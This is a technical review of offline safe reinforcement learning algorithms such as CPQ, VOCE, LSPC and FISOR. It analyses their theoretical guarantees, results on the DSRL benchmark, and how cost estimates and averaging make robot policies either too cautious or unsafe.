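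But the theorem also requires β to be positive wherever ν is, since the ratio would otherwise be infinite. It therefore covers squeezing past a trolley if the operators did so twice in 62 visits, but not if they never did. If the estimates were stored in a table, the extra term would raise the estimated cost of a never-recorded action without limit, because no data would counteract it. A neural network does not guarantee this, because the same parameters also determine its estimates for recorded actions.

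The proof also contains an error, the claim that I − γP has only non-negative entries. For a robot that alternates between two states, the matrix has rows (1, −0.99) and (−0.99, 1). Its inverse has no negative entries, as Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023) correctly state in *VOCE*. The conclusion still holds once this is corrected. The inverse equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so each action's estimate rises by at least its own term, (α/2)(ν/β), which is at least α/(2ε) for an out-of-distribution action. Costs are never negative, so α = 2εκ is enough. With κ = 2.5 and ε = 0.1, α is 0.5.

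The second theorem guarantees that the final policy's estimated cost is at most κ, but the true cost may be higher. Safety in use therefore depends on the first theorem, in which estimates are deliberately raised only for unfamiliar actions. The second theorem also requires every recorded state to have at least one action that passes the test. Its bound on lost reward is very loose. For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the largest possible return is 100, and the bound falls below that only if the critics' squared error is below about 0.00000006.

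### Three robots and an accidental margin

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots that hop, walk or run. The cost was joint torque, to imitate a need to limit motor wear, and its discounted total could not exceed 30. Each dataset had two million samples, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. The baselines included Lagrangian versions of the offline algorithms BCQ and BEAR, the algorithm from *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, and a policy trained to imitate the safe half of the data.

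CPQ earned more reward than the other methods while staying within the limit. The two Lagrangian methods earned less, partly because their multipliers made training oscillate, and the algorithm from *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* diverged on all three robots. CPQ also adapted to other limits, whereas imitating the safe data works only for the limit that the safe policy was trained to meet.

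However, torque is an easy cost to learn because it arises at every step and follows directly from the action. The critic has millions of examples and can reasonably predict a higher cost for a stronger push. Contacts in a warehouse, by contrast, are rare and depend on what is nearby. CPQ has been both too cautious and unsafe on tasks with costs like these, as Wang and Zhang (2026) confirmed in a comparison in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

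In the torque experiments, CPQ's cost sometimes fell below the limit. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which sometimes misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar and so inflated their costs. This created an unintended safety margin, whose size depends on the autoencoder's errors, not on how uncertain the cost estimate is. Xu and colleagues expect better detection to improve performance, but it would also remove this margin and leave the policy nearer the limit, where underestimating the cost causes a violation.

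Mistaking a familiar action for an unfamiliar one can make a policy less safe. If the autoencoder misclassifies hard braking as unfamiliar, CPQ removes the robot's safest response to a trolley and leaves it with riskier ones.

### A price on unfamiliar actions

CPQ's test is all or nothing: under a limit of 2.5, an estimate of 2.6 rules an action out and an estimate of 2.4 lets it through. VOCE, the algorithm of Guan and colleagues, also raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions but turns it into a price. It computes an improved distribution over actions,

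q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a))/η)

and trains the policy to imitate it. Here η controls how far one update can move the policy. With λ = 2 and η = 1, raising an action's estimated cost from 2 to 3 makes it about seven times less likely, but a high enough reward can still outweigh that. VOCE also lowers the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions.

Its theory has the same gap as CPQ's for actions that never appear in the data, but it does allow for sampling error. With high probability, the estimated cost is at least the true cost if the weight χ on the inflation term is at least

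C · c_max / ((1 − γ)√n) · β/ν

where n is the number of records of the action in that state, c_max is the largest cost of one step and C is a constant. Take γ = 0.99 and set C and c_max to 1. For an action with 100 records that makes up a tenth of the data in its state, and that ν always proposes, χ has to be at least 1. VOCE adjusts χ automatically, and in the recorded training runs it fell towards zero. The theorem then gives no assurance about the final policy.

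The experiments used a point-shaped robot and a car that had to reach goals or press buttons among obstacles. Guan and colleagues prepared datasets in which 80%, 60% or 40% of trajectories were safe. VOCE earned more reward than COptiDICE and two Lagrangian methods on every task. It stayed within the cost limit on the goal tasks. On the button tasks, which have moving obstacles, it exceeded the limit when few trajectories were safe, though its costs were lower than those of the other methods. The comparison did not include CPQ. VOCE needed about 3 seconds per training step, compared with 0.11 seconds or less for the others.

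In a further test without the inflated costs, VOCE earned about the same reward or slightly more, but its cost exceeded the limit on some tasks. Inflating the costs therefore prevented violations on those tasks with little or no loss of reward.

Guan and colleagues also varied the share of safe trajectories from 50% to 100%. VOCE did best when 70% to 90% were safe. When all were safe, reward could fall and cost could even rise. One possible reason is that a critic trained only on safe episodes has few examples of what leads to high cost. The result supports Xu and colleagues' objection to deleting unsafe data.

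### Higher costs where the data are sparse

Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, inflate costs before training starts. They are concerned with interpolation errors, which occur inside the range of the data but where records are sparse. In small problems, they multiply each recorded cost by

1 + α/√n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of times the logs contain that action in that state. With α = 1, the multiplier is 1.71 for two records and 1.1 for 100. Any offline algorithm can then train on the altered logs.

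Multiplication cannot correct a recorded cost of zero, though. If both recorded attempts to squeeze past a trolley happened to succeed, their immediate cost is zero, and multiplying it by 1.71 leaves it at zero. Adding α/√n instead would raise the rare action's estimated cost above zero.

With continuous positions and speeds, almost no state occurs twice, so counting does not work. Cho and Sun group the recorded states into clusters and measure each cluster's spread, the average squared distance from its centre. They use an exponential formula to turn the standardised spreads into cost multipliers, with a minimum of 1. If equal numbers of steps have standardised spreads of −1, 0 and 1, the formula doubles costs in the widest cluster and leaves the other two unchanged.

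The multiplier depends only on the state, so braking for a trolley and squeezing past it get the same multiplier, however often the operators did each. Because the spread is an average, it doesn't depend on the number of records, so five records close together look as well covered as 5,000 equally close together.

Cho and Sun replaced the adversary in COptiDICE with the multipliers. On random problems like those Lee and colleagues used, their version performed about as well as the full COptiDICE and took less computation. In the continuous test, which was balancing a pole on a moving cart, the method stayed within the limit and earned more reward than a version that multiplied every cost by the same constant.

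This is one of the few direct comparisons between implicit and explicit margins. Multiplying every cost by 1.25 under a limit of 25 is the same as lowering the limit to 20, so the constant multiplier amounts to an explicit margin. At similar safety, the margin that varied with the data reduced reward less. But the evidence comes from one simple task, and Cho and Sun chose the constant by trial and error, which a designer with only logs could not do.

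### A policy that generates only familiar, low-cost actions

CPQ has to recognise an unfamiliar action after the policy has proposed it. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an autoencoder to generate the actions in the first place. Their method, LSPC, trains it to reproduce recorded actions, but gives each one the weight

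exp(2 · (V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a)))

where V_c is the typical future cost in that state. If V_c is 2, an action with a future cost of 1.5 gets a weight of 2.7 and an action with a future cost of 3 gets 0.14. The decoder therefore learns mostly low-cost actions.

LSPC then limits the codes given to the decoder. Each of the 32 components usually has to lie between −0.25 and 0.25, near the centre of the standard normal distribution, where the decoder was trained most. A cautious version picks a code at random from this range. The main version, LSPC-O, trains another network to search the range for the code that earns the most reward.

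LSPC's critics are also conservative. They are trained only on recorded actions, so they never have to extrapolate to actions chosen by the new policy. LSPC also takes the higher of two cost estimates and uses a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates.

This training does not use the cost limit. A designer adjusts the cost by changing the range of codes, but Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formula linking the two. On a driving task, a wider range raised both reward and cost. For most tasks in one group, they widened the range to 0.6 because costs were low enough to allow it.

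LSPC was tested on 28 simulated tasks with three cost limits each. Averaged over the limits, LSPC-O's cost was below the limit on every task. It averaged 20% to 29% of the limit in each of the three groups of tasks, so the method had a large implicit safety margin. Imitating only safe trajectories earned far less reward than LSPC-O on the driving tasks (0.18 against 0.72 on a normalised scale) but almost as much on the other two groups.

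Wang and Zhang reran LSPC on 17 of these tasks with a limit of 10, and it exceeded the limit on eight. Averaging over limits may explain part of the difference. A policy with 14 contacts breaks a limit of 10 but meets limits of 20 and 40, and its normalised costs of 1.4, 0.7 and 0.35 average 0.82, which is below 1 and so counts as safe. LSPC is especially likely to pass on average while breaking the lowest limit, because it does not become more cautious when the limit falls.

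Tests of individual components show which parts make the method safe. When the autoencoder instead learned high-reward actions and the other network looked for low cost, a narrow range contained too few safe actions. Widening the range lowered both cost and reward. With a symmetric error measure, the cautious version stayed safe, but the costs of LSPC-O rose because, according to Koirala and colleagues, the reward-seeking network can exploit inaccuracies in the decoder. The same selection effect makes the policy that looks best among many perform worse than expected.

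The theory adds little support. Koirala and colleagues derive that violations vanish as the dataset grows, but their proof replaces an average over the states the best policy visits with an average over the recorded states, and assumes the second is at least as large. This step removes policy shift, the main difficulty of learning offline, from the calculation. For example, if the learned policy errs only in a crowded aisle that makes up 10% of the logs and 90% of the best policy's steps, the average over the best policy's states is nine times the average over the recorded states.

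### What each method treats as unfamiliar

The methods differ most clearly when the logs cover a place well but no operator ever took a particular action. The table shows what each method does when that action is squeezing past a trolley.

| Method | Test of familiarity | Effect on squeezing past |
|---|---|---|
| CPQ | Unusual code from the encoder | Forbidden, if the encoder detects it and its estimate passes the limit |
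| VOCE | Low probability in the data compared with ν | More expensive, but with no guarantee for an action without records |
| Sparsity multiplier | Few records, or a wide cluster of states | None in continuous tasks, because the place is familiar |
| LSPC | Code outside the central range | Unlikely to occur, unless the decoder produces it by mistake |

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost critics and estimates an action's cost as their average prediction plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If three critics predict 1, 2 and 3, adding one standard deviation gives about 2.8, which exceeds the warehouse's discounted limit. If all three make the same wrong prediction, the standard deviation is zero, so nothing is added to the average.

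*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains a classifier to separate safe from unsafe state-action pairs for a given cost limit. An autoencoder produces slightly altered copies of recorded pairs, and each copy keeps the label of its original. Reusing the label assumes that similar actions in similar states lead to similar violations. This assumption is least reliable next to a trolley, where a few centimetres are the difference between passing it and scraping it.

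### Checking actions during use

The most recent methods also check actions for safety while the policy runs. Hu and colleagues train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate the logs, and use reward and cost critics to steer it towards better actions. When the policy runs, the method uses the critics to choose the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is acceptable. It never labels unfamiliar actions as unsafe, and in training it uses the lower of two cost estimates, which favours underestimates. They still report better reward and safety than strong alternatives on 38 tasks, possibly because imitation keeps most candidate actions familiar.

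Wang and Zhang's method starts from plain imitation of recorded trajectories with low cost and high reward. Before each action, two networks each estimate the probability that the action causes no violation and leads to a state from which the robot can remain safe. If the lower estimate is below 0.99, the method compares the original action with nine variations and takes whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost. Its average cost was within the limit on all 17 tasks, and the averages for the two groups of tasks were 3% and 4% of the limit.

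On eight of the tasks, they also tried taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost at every step. This earned much less reward and had a higher actual cost than intervening only after a failed check. When the lowest of ten estimates is chosen at every step, errors in the cost critic can affect the choice of action much more often.

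## What a common benchmark shows about excess and insufficient caution

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ with a limit on motor torque, and Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE with limits on joint speeds and angles, so the two papers don't show which method was safer. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the shared benchmark DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), with tasks, recorded data and working versions of the main algorithms. Most later papers report DSRL scores.

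### Tasks, data and scores

DSRL has 38 tasks and more than 75,000 recorded trajectories. Twenty-one tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects, move in circles or run under a speed limit. Eight shorter tasks come from Bullet Safety Gym, where a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs between two boundaries or moves in a circle. The other nine are driving tasks in the simulator MetaDrive.

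Liu and colleagues produced the data by training online algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and recording what the policies did. They then thinned out groups of trajectories with nearly the same total reward and cost. The remaining data range from very cautious to very reckless behaviour. Logs from a real warehouse would probably cover a narrower range, since operators don't deliberately vary how many contacts they allow.

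The benchmark rescales each policy's reward return R:

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. The highest may come from a trajectory that exceeds the cost limit, so even the best safe policy can score well below 1. A negative score means the policy's return was below r_min. Normalised cost is the measured cost divided by the cost limit.

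Each score in the original paper is an average over 180 episodes, with 20 episodes for each combination of three cost limits and three training runs. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two groups. Some of these limits hardly constrain anything. In the Bullet task CarRun, the highest total cost of any recorded trajectory is 40, so the loosest limit excludes none of the data.

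### One method, both failures

The 2023 results showed that the same method can be not nearly cautious enough on one task and far too cautious on another. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost. The averages cover the 15 Safety Gymnasium tasks and three driving tasks that Liu and colleagues chose as representative. CarButton1 is a Safety Gymnasium task in which a car must press buttons among moving obstacles.

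| Method | CarButton1 | Safety Gymnasium average | Driving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0.03 / 1.38 | 0.34 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 2.09 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.04 / 1.63 | 0.41 / 2.88 | 0.51 / 1.01 |
| CPQ | 0.42 / 9.66 | 0.36 / 3.15 | −0.06 / 0.05 |
| COptiDICE | −0.08 / 1.68 | 0.23 / 1.54 | 0.55 / 2.22 |

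CPQ's cost on CarButton1 was almost ten times the limit. In driving, its cost was only 5% of the limit, but it earned less reward than the worst recorded driver. COptiDICE was not cautious enough in driving, where it earned good rewards but incurred more than twice the permitted cost. Across all 38 tasks, CPQ exceeded the limit on 18 and COptiDICE on 30.

Imitating only the safe trajectories, the simplest of these methods, exceeded the limit on seven tasks. A single task with a cost of 3.25 raises its driving average to 1.20, but its average over all nine driving tasks is 0.58. On all 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, discarding the unsafe trajectories before imitation lowered the cost from 3.03 to 0.75 and the reward from 0.46 to 0.34.

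Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to errors in the cost estimate. Suppose the warehouse robot has a discounted cost limit of 2.5, braking for a trolley has a true future cost of 1, and squeezing past has a true future cost of 4. If the critic underestimates the cost of squeezing past by 2, that action passes CPQ's test and the robot takes the risk. If the critic instead overestimates the cost of braking by 2, neither action passes, so the algorithm ignores the reward of both.

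Lagrangian methods can fail in the same two ways. An underestimate lets λ fall while the policy breaks the limit. If the estimate is so high that no policy can bring it below the limit, λ keeps rising until reward hardly affects the policy.

This explanation is inferred from the scores and doesn't show why CPQ's error changes direction between tasks. One possible reason is that driving has more complex observations and less data. Each driving observation contains 261 numbers and each task has 1,000 trajectories, compared with 88 numbers and 2,656 trajectories on CarButton1. CPQ may therefore treat more of the policy's actions as unfamiliar and inflate their estimated cost.

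Episode length seems to matter too. Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym have almost identical tasks in which a car drives in a circle between boundaries. Imitation of safe trajectories had costs of 1.38 and 3.38 on the two Safety Gymnasium versions and 0.84 on the Bullet version. Liu and colleagues suggest that Safety Gymnasium's longer episodes, 500 steps instead of 300, make the task harder. This fits the earlier result that an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps.

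### Thinner data and misleading records

Liu and colleagues also tested the methods after removing part of the data. Costs rose for most algorithms, and CPQ and the Lagrangian version of BCQ were especially sensitive. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts actions as a sequence and takes the cost limit as an input, was little affected.

In a second test, they relabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories with a cost below the limit and a high reward. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose.

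A faulty contact sensor could do the same to the warehouse logs. Suppose it records 20 contacts instead of 65 in a tenth of the reckless operators' episodes. Their recorded average falls only from 65 to 60.5, but the mislabelled episodes now rank as the best in the logs because they appear both fast and safe. Pessimism offers little protection against this error because it raises cost estimates where records are scarce, regardless of whether they are accurate.

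The third test removed the high-reward half of the low-cost trajectories. The remaining data is called a tempting dataset because almost all of its high-reward trajectories also have high costs. On the Bullet tasks, training on tempting data usually raised both rewards and costs. Removing the high-reward half of the high-cost trajectories instead tended to make the policies safer.

### Generating safer data

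In *OASIS* (2024), Yao, Cen and colleagues try to learn safe policies from tempting data. An algorithm that stays close to such data inherits their high cost. Giving more weight to the safe, rewarding steps helps if there are enough of them, but tempting data contain too few.

OASIS therefore generates new data with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample in small steps. The model learns from the logs to produce short sequences of states that match a target reward and cost, and OASIS sets the target cost at or below the limit. A second network infers the action that leads from each state to the next, and two more estimate the rewards and costs. The Lagrangian version of BCQ then trains on the generated data. Setting the target cost below the limit works like an explicit safety margin on the data instead of the policy.

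Yao and colleagues tested this on six Bullet tasks with a limit of 20. Trained on the tempting data, the Lagrangian version of BCQ had an average reward of 0.78 and an average cost of 3.2 times the limit. Trained on the generated data, the same algorithm had a reward of 0.55 and a cost of 0.53, and it stayed within the limit on all six tasks. The loss of reward was very uneven. On the task where a drone has to run, it fell from 0.76 to 0.13, but on the car's circle task only from 0.79 to 0.76. (These rewards are fractions of the highest recorded return, so they are not on the DSRL scale.)

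The approach moves the estimation problem from the policy to the data. If the network that estimates costs misses contacts, the generated data look safe but train the policy to behave unsafely. The results also depend on settings with no obvious connection to safety. On the ball's circle task, increasing the denoising steps from 20 to 40 raised the cost from 45% to 99% of the limit and barely changed the reward.

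On the same task, a policy could learn from a generated dataset less than 2% the size of the original. The diffusion model still learned from the original data, so this result doesn't mean that a designer could collect only 2% as many logs.

### When reward and cost pull in opposite directions

Guo and colleagues' algorithm, DRCORL, leaves the data unchanged and controls each training step. It computes two gradients, which are the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters would raise reward fastest (g_r) or lower cost fastest (g_c). With a cost limit of 25 and a slack of 5 on each side, it follows g_r alone when the estimated cost is 20 or less, and g_c alone when it is 30 or more.

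Inside the band it combines the two. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, it averages them. Otherwise, it first removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r · g_c / |g_c|²) g_c

and likewise for g_c. Suppose g_r is (3, 0) and g_c is (−0.6, 0.8). Their plain average, (1.2, 0.4), would raise the cost, because the reward gradient is three times as long. After the correction they become (1.92, 1.44) and (0, 0.8), and their average, (0.96, 1.12), improves both reward and cost.

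DRCORL's safety margin comes from its cost estimate, which it raises where several critics disagree. The band alone doesn't create a margin, because if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both corrected gradients are zero and training stops, even if the estimated cost is 28.

To keep the policy near the data, DRCORL trains a diffusion model to imitate the logs and penalises the policy for actions that have a low probability under that model. This penalty lets the policy copy one group of operators without copying another. The finished policy is a small network that doesn't need the diffusion model, so it can choose actions quickly.

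The main comparison used a cost limit of 10 on four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. DRCORL stayed within the cost limit on all four, with an average reward of 0.79 and an average cost of about half the limit. Imitating all the data produced an average reward of 0.88, but its average cost was about ten times the limit. DRCORL's reward was therefore about a tenth lower, and its cost about 95% lower. However, these tasks have no obstacles, and their costs are comparatively easy to predict.

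### Choosing the price of cost during training

Chemingui and colleagues, whose algorithm is called O3SRL, replace the continuously changing multiplier λ with a short list of candidates, usually five values from 0 to 5. After every ten updates of the policy, the algorithm draws a value from the list at random. It then adjusts the probability of the value it last used:

new P(λ) ∝ P(λ) · exp(−ηV / P(λ))

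V is the estimated value of the policy when each unit of cost above the limit is penalized by λ, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Dividing by P(λ) compensates for the algorithm rarely drawing some values of λ. The adjustment makes values of λ with a low V more likely. These are the high values if the policy exceeds the limit and the low values if it stays well below the limit.

This avoids a separate off-policy evaluation in every round. But the convergence proof assumes that V is correct on average, which may not hold when there is extrapolation error. The proof also applies to an average of all the policies from training, whereas the practical version returns the last one.

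With a cost limit of 5, O3SRL kept its average cost below the limit on all eight Bullet tasks, which none of the eight methods it was compared with did. Its cost averaged only 16% of the limit, and its reward averaged 0.51. With a limit of 10, it stayed within the limit on six of seven Safety Gymnasium tasks.

A tight limit lowered the reward on the four Bullet tasks that Chemingui and colleagues repeated with looser limits. Raising the limit from 5 to 40 increased the reward from 0.25 to 0.53 for the running ball and from 0.49 to 0.65 for the circling drone, but only from 0.32 to 0.38 for the running drone.

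The circling-drone experiments also tested each λ as a fixed weight. With a cost limit of 40, the three lowest values exceeded it, and the better of the other two earned a reward of 0.52 while using 8% of the limit. Changing λ during training, as O3SRL does, let the policy earn 0.65 and use 85% of the limit.

O3SRL still depends on the largest λ in its list. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost, at a limit of 5.

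| Largest λ | Ball in a circle | Car in a circle | Drone in a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 / 7.20 | 0.75 / 8.07 | 0.79 / 13.32 |
| 5 | 0.62 / 0.06 | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.58 / 0.01 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.37 / 0.00 |

If the largest λ is too low, some violations add more reward than the penalty subtracts, and no value on the list can prevent them. If it is too high, the policy loses reward by being safer than necessary. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, so 5 may be wrong for another problem.

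### The newest comparison

In November 2026, Keswani and colleagues compared eight methods on 26 DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 10 for Safety Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. Their own method, FOCAL, kept its average cost within the limit on every task. The only other method that did also builds on the hard constraint.

The reward lost by staying within the cost limit varied widely between tasks. On the hopping robot, FOCAL earned 0.83 with zero cost, more than imitation of all the data earned with a cost 14 times the limit. On the two tasks in which a car presses buttons, FOCAL earned −0.01 and 0.00, about the same as the worst recorded trajectory. A policy that meets the limit there does almost nothing useful. On the driving tasks, FOCAL averaged a reward of 0.35 with a cost at 70% of the limit, while LSPC earned 0.59 but exceeded the limit by 22%.

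CPQ failed in the same two ways in this comparison. On CarButton1, its cost was about 400 per episode, 40 times the limit, although the highest cost of any recorded trajectory on that task is 250. Its average reward in driving was again −0.06.

Newer methods can also be too cautious on some tasks and not cautious enough on others. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, tested CCAC, a 2025 method that takes the cost limit as an input, on all 38 tasks with the original three limits per task. Its average cost was 3.18 times the limit in Safety Gymnasium. In the driving tasks, its cost was only 7% of the limit, and its reward was −0.06.

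### How averages hide violations

An average over several limits can hide a violation of the strictest one, and may have done so for LSPC. If the limits are 10, 20 and 40 and a policy has the same cost under each, it counts as safe up to a cost of 17.

Several recent papers avoid this problem by using one strict limit. Hu and colleagues set it at 10 for every task. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same limit, and its method met it on 36 of 38 tasks. A stricter limit can change the ranking of methods. Imitating safe trajectories met the averaged criterion on six of the eight Bullet tasks in 2023, but met a limit of 5 on only one of them when Chemingui and colleagues tested it.

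Averages over tasks can also hide violations of the cost limit. *DexDICE* (2026) reports an average cost below the limit in all three groups of tasks, but its method exceeded the limit on seven of the 38 tasks.

A designer deploys a single trained policy, which can also be unsafe when the average cost over training runs is within the limit. The published standard deviation sometimes reveals this. The standard deviation of three non-negative numbers is at most √3 times their mean, and it reaches that value only if two of them are zero. For O3SRL on the running drone, the mean normalised cost over three runs is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 1.18, which is √3 times as large. Two runs therefore had practically no cost, and the third had about twice the permitted cost. For FOCAL on one of the car's goal tasks, the mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 1.10, so at least one run had about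 1.9 times the permitted cost.

Even for a single run, the mean over 20 episodes is a poor measure of the risk of rare accidents. An accident that happens once in 1,000 episodes has a 98% chance of not appearing in 20. If an episode's cost can be as high as 100, the Hoeffding margin for 20 episodes at 95% confidence is about 27, which is too wide to certify a limit of 10 even if every test episode had zero cost. *Certified Safety Curation* uses five training runs and reports 95% confidence intervals for its main results, but it too counts a method as safe if the method's mean cost is within the limit.

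### Why scores differ between papers

The same method can score very differently in different papers. LSPC's average costs were 20% to 29% of the limit in the original paper but 101% to 124% when Brahmanage and Kumar measured them with the same three limits per task.

Some tables may also mix results from different tests. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) propose a method that takes the higher of two cost critics' estimates and penalises those above the limit. Its normalised cost is below 1 on all 12 tasks, but they don't state the limit. On three tasks, their scores for five older methods match those of Keswani and colleagues to two decimals, so both papers probably took them from an earlier one. But on the ball's circle task, imitating all the data has a cost 31 times the limit in one paper and 10 times in the other.

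Part of the variation may come from tuning in the simulator, as was done for LSPC and COptiDICE. Guo and colleagues also compared three schedules for the penalty that keeps the policy near the data, and judged them by how well the resulting policies performed.

Chemingui and colleagues object to a fixed λ because choosing one normally requires trial runs, which the offline setting rules out. But they chose 5 as the largest λ by comparing policies in the simulator, which a designer with only logs cannot do. For the circling drone, choosing 2 would have led to 13 times the permitted cost, and choosing 10 would have lost a quarter of the reward.

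## Experiments with limits that must hold in every state

A limit on expected cost can permit a disaster even when the cost estimate is exact, because many harmless episodes can offset a terrible one. A safety margin does little to prevent this. With a margin of 5, the warehouse robot could still make 400 contacts in one episode out of 20 if it made none in the other 19.

Setting the cost limit to zero would rule this out, because costs are never negative and an average of zero means that no episode can include a contact. But Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, point out that a learned cost critic can hardly enforce such a limit, because its estimates always contain some error and a prediction of 0.01 would be enough to reject a perfectly safe policy. A limit of zero also makes the Slater constant zero, so training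 cannot aim below the limit, and the guarantees of zero violation that need this slack no longer apply.

In some situations, no policy can avoid a violation. Even the safest policy in the warehouse makes 5 contacts per episode, so a designer would first have to define a violation more narrowly, for example as a collision above walking pace. Methods for hard constraints then apply the safety margin by restricting which states the policy may enter.

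### Feasible regions and braking distances

The feasible region is the set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever. For example, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/2a = 10 m to stop. If it is 8 m from a stop line, it has not yet broken any rule, but it is certain to cross the line, so its state is infeasible.

A cautious designer might assume that the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s². The stopping distance is then 12.5 m, which includes a safety margin of 2.5 m. This margin excludes states between 10 and 12.5 m from the line, where the vehicle could in fact still stop. It also lowers the maximum allowed speed by about 11% at every distance, to 8.9 m/s at 10 m from the line.

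Overestimating the braking deceleration makes the region too large. If the designer assumes 6 m/s², the vehicle starts braking 8.3 m from the line and crosses it at about 4 m/s.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the region with a function h(s) that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. For the vehicle, h can be the number of metres past the line, negative before it. The value of a state is the worst h that the best policy cannot avoid:

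V_h(s) = min over policies of max over t of h(sₜ)

A vehicle 15 m from the line can stop 5 m short, so its value is −5. At 8 m it overshoots by 2 m, so its value is 2. The feasible region contains all states with a value of zero or less. Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is fixed, and its backup is

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

This backup keeps the worst value from any single step, whereas a cost critic adds up future costs. The discount factor γ makes repeated backups converge, and the result approaches the exact value as γ approaches 1.

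### Learning the region from logs

Zheng and colleagues built this backup into an offline algorithm called FISOR. Benchmark logs record only whether a step incurred a cost, so FISOR sets h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. These numbers determine how far ahead the algorithm can detect an unavoidable violation. If the violation is n steps away, the formula gives the state a value of 26γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, that stays positive up to 324 steps before the violation. If h were 1 in unsafe states, the limit would be 68 steps, and earlier states would wrongly count as feasible.

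V_h(s) should be the lowest Q_h of any action in state s, but searching over all actions would include unrecorded ones, whose Q_h estimates are unreliable. FISOR instead fits V_h to the recorded actions, weighting errors by 0.9 for actions whose Q_h is below V_h and by 0.1 for those above. This pulls V_h towards the Q_h of the safest recorded action.

This approximation creates an implicit margin. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state are braking, which is safe and has a value of −1, and the other half lead straight to a collision, with a value of about 25. The fitted V_h is about 1.6, so the state counts as infeasible even though braking is safe. Braking would have to make up nearly three quarters of the records for the state to count as feasible. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, about a fifth would be enough. Zheng and colleagues likewise observed that a weaker asymmetry makes the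 feasible region smaller and the policy more conservative.

FISOR also uses the higher of two hazard critics' values, which further shrinks the region it treats as feasible. If each critic wrongly rejects 10% of feasible states and their errors are independent, using the higher value wrongly rejects 19%.

Randomness can make the region too large. Training fits Q_h to an average over recorded next states, so an action with a small chance of collision gets a weighted average of −1 and 25. This average stays below zero as long as the probability of an immediate collision is under about 3.9%. An algorithm designed to forbid every violation would therefore accept a 3% chance of one at each step. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that FISOR can have difficulty with disturbances and probabilistic constraints.

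### Acting where no safe option exists

FISOR trains its policy to imitate the logs, with a weight on each recorded action. In a feasible state, actions with a positive Q_h get a weight of zero, and the others get more weight the more reward they promise. In an infeasible state, reward plays no part, and the weight is

exp(−5 · (Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)))

If hard braking has a hazard value 0.6 lower than a gentle turn, its weight is about 20 times as large.

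A Lagrange multiplier works badly in infeasible states because no action can reduce the predicted violation to zero, so the multiplier keeps growing. If the same multiplier applies everywhere, reward eventually stops mattering in safe states too. FISOR's rule acts like an infinite penalty on violations in infeasible states and does not change how the policy pursues reward elsewhere. FISOR also learns the hazard values independently of the policy, so the two cannot make each other oscillate.

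The table shows average results on the eight Bullet tasks of the DSRL benchmark, with a cost limit of 5.

| Method | Normalised reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0.72 | 10.58 |
| FISOR | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| FISOR with a region based on a cost critic | −0.03 | 1.12 |
| Reachability with a multiplier that varies by state | −0.08 | 17.13 |

Zheng and colleagues adapted the multiplier method, which was designed for online training, by adding a penalty for leaving the data. On the driving tasks it was too cautious, with a cost of 27% of the limit and a reward of −0.05. The comparison favours FISOR's approach but doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for infeasible states, because the two methods also differ in how they represent and train the policy.

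A more direct test gave recorded steps in infeasible states a weight of zero, so the policy had no training in how to recover. Across six tasks with a simulated car, the average cost rose from 0.53 to 4.09 times the limit. This supports having a recovery rule but does not show that FISOR's is the best one.

The feasible region based on a cost critic was too small, because errors kept the predicted cost of many safe states above zero. Using this region removed nearly all reward without reliably improving safety, as the cost exceeded the limit on two of the eight tasks. One possible reason is that FISOR rules out dangerous actions only in states it classifies as feasible. In other states it only makes them less likely, so dangerous actions remain possible in safe states that are wrongly labelled infeasible.

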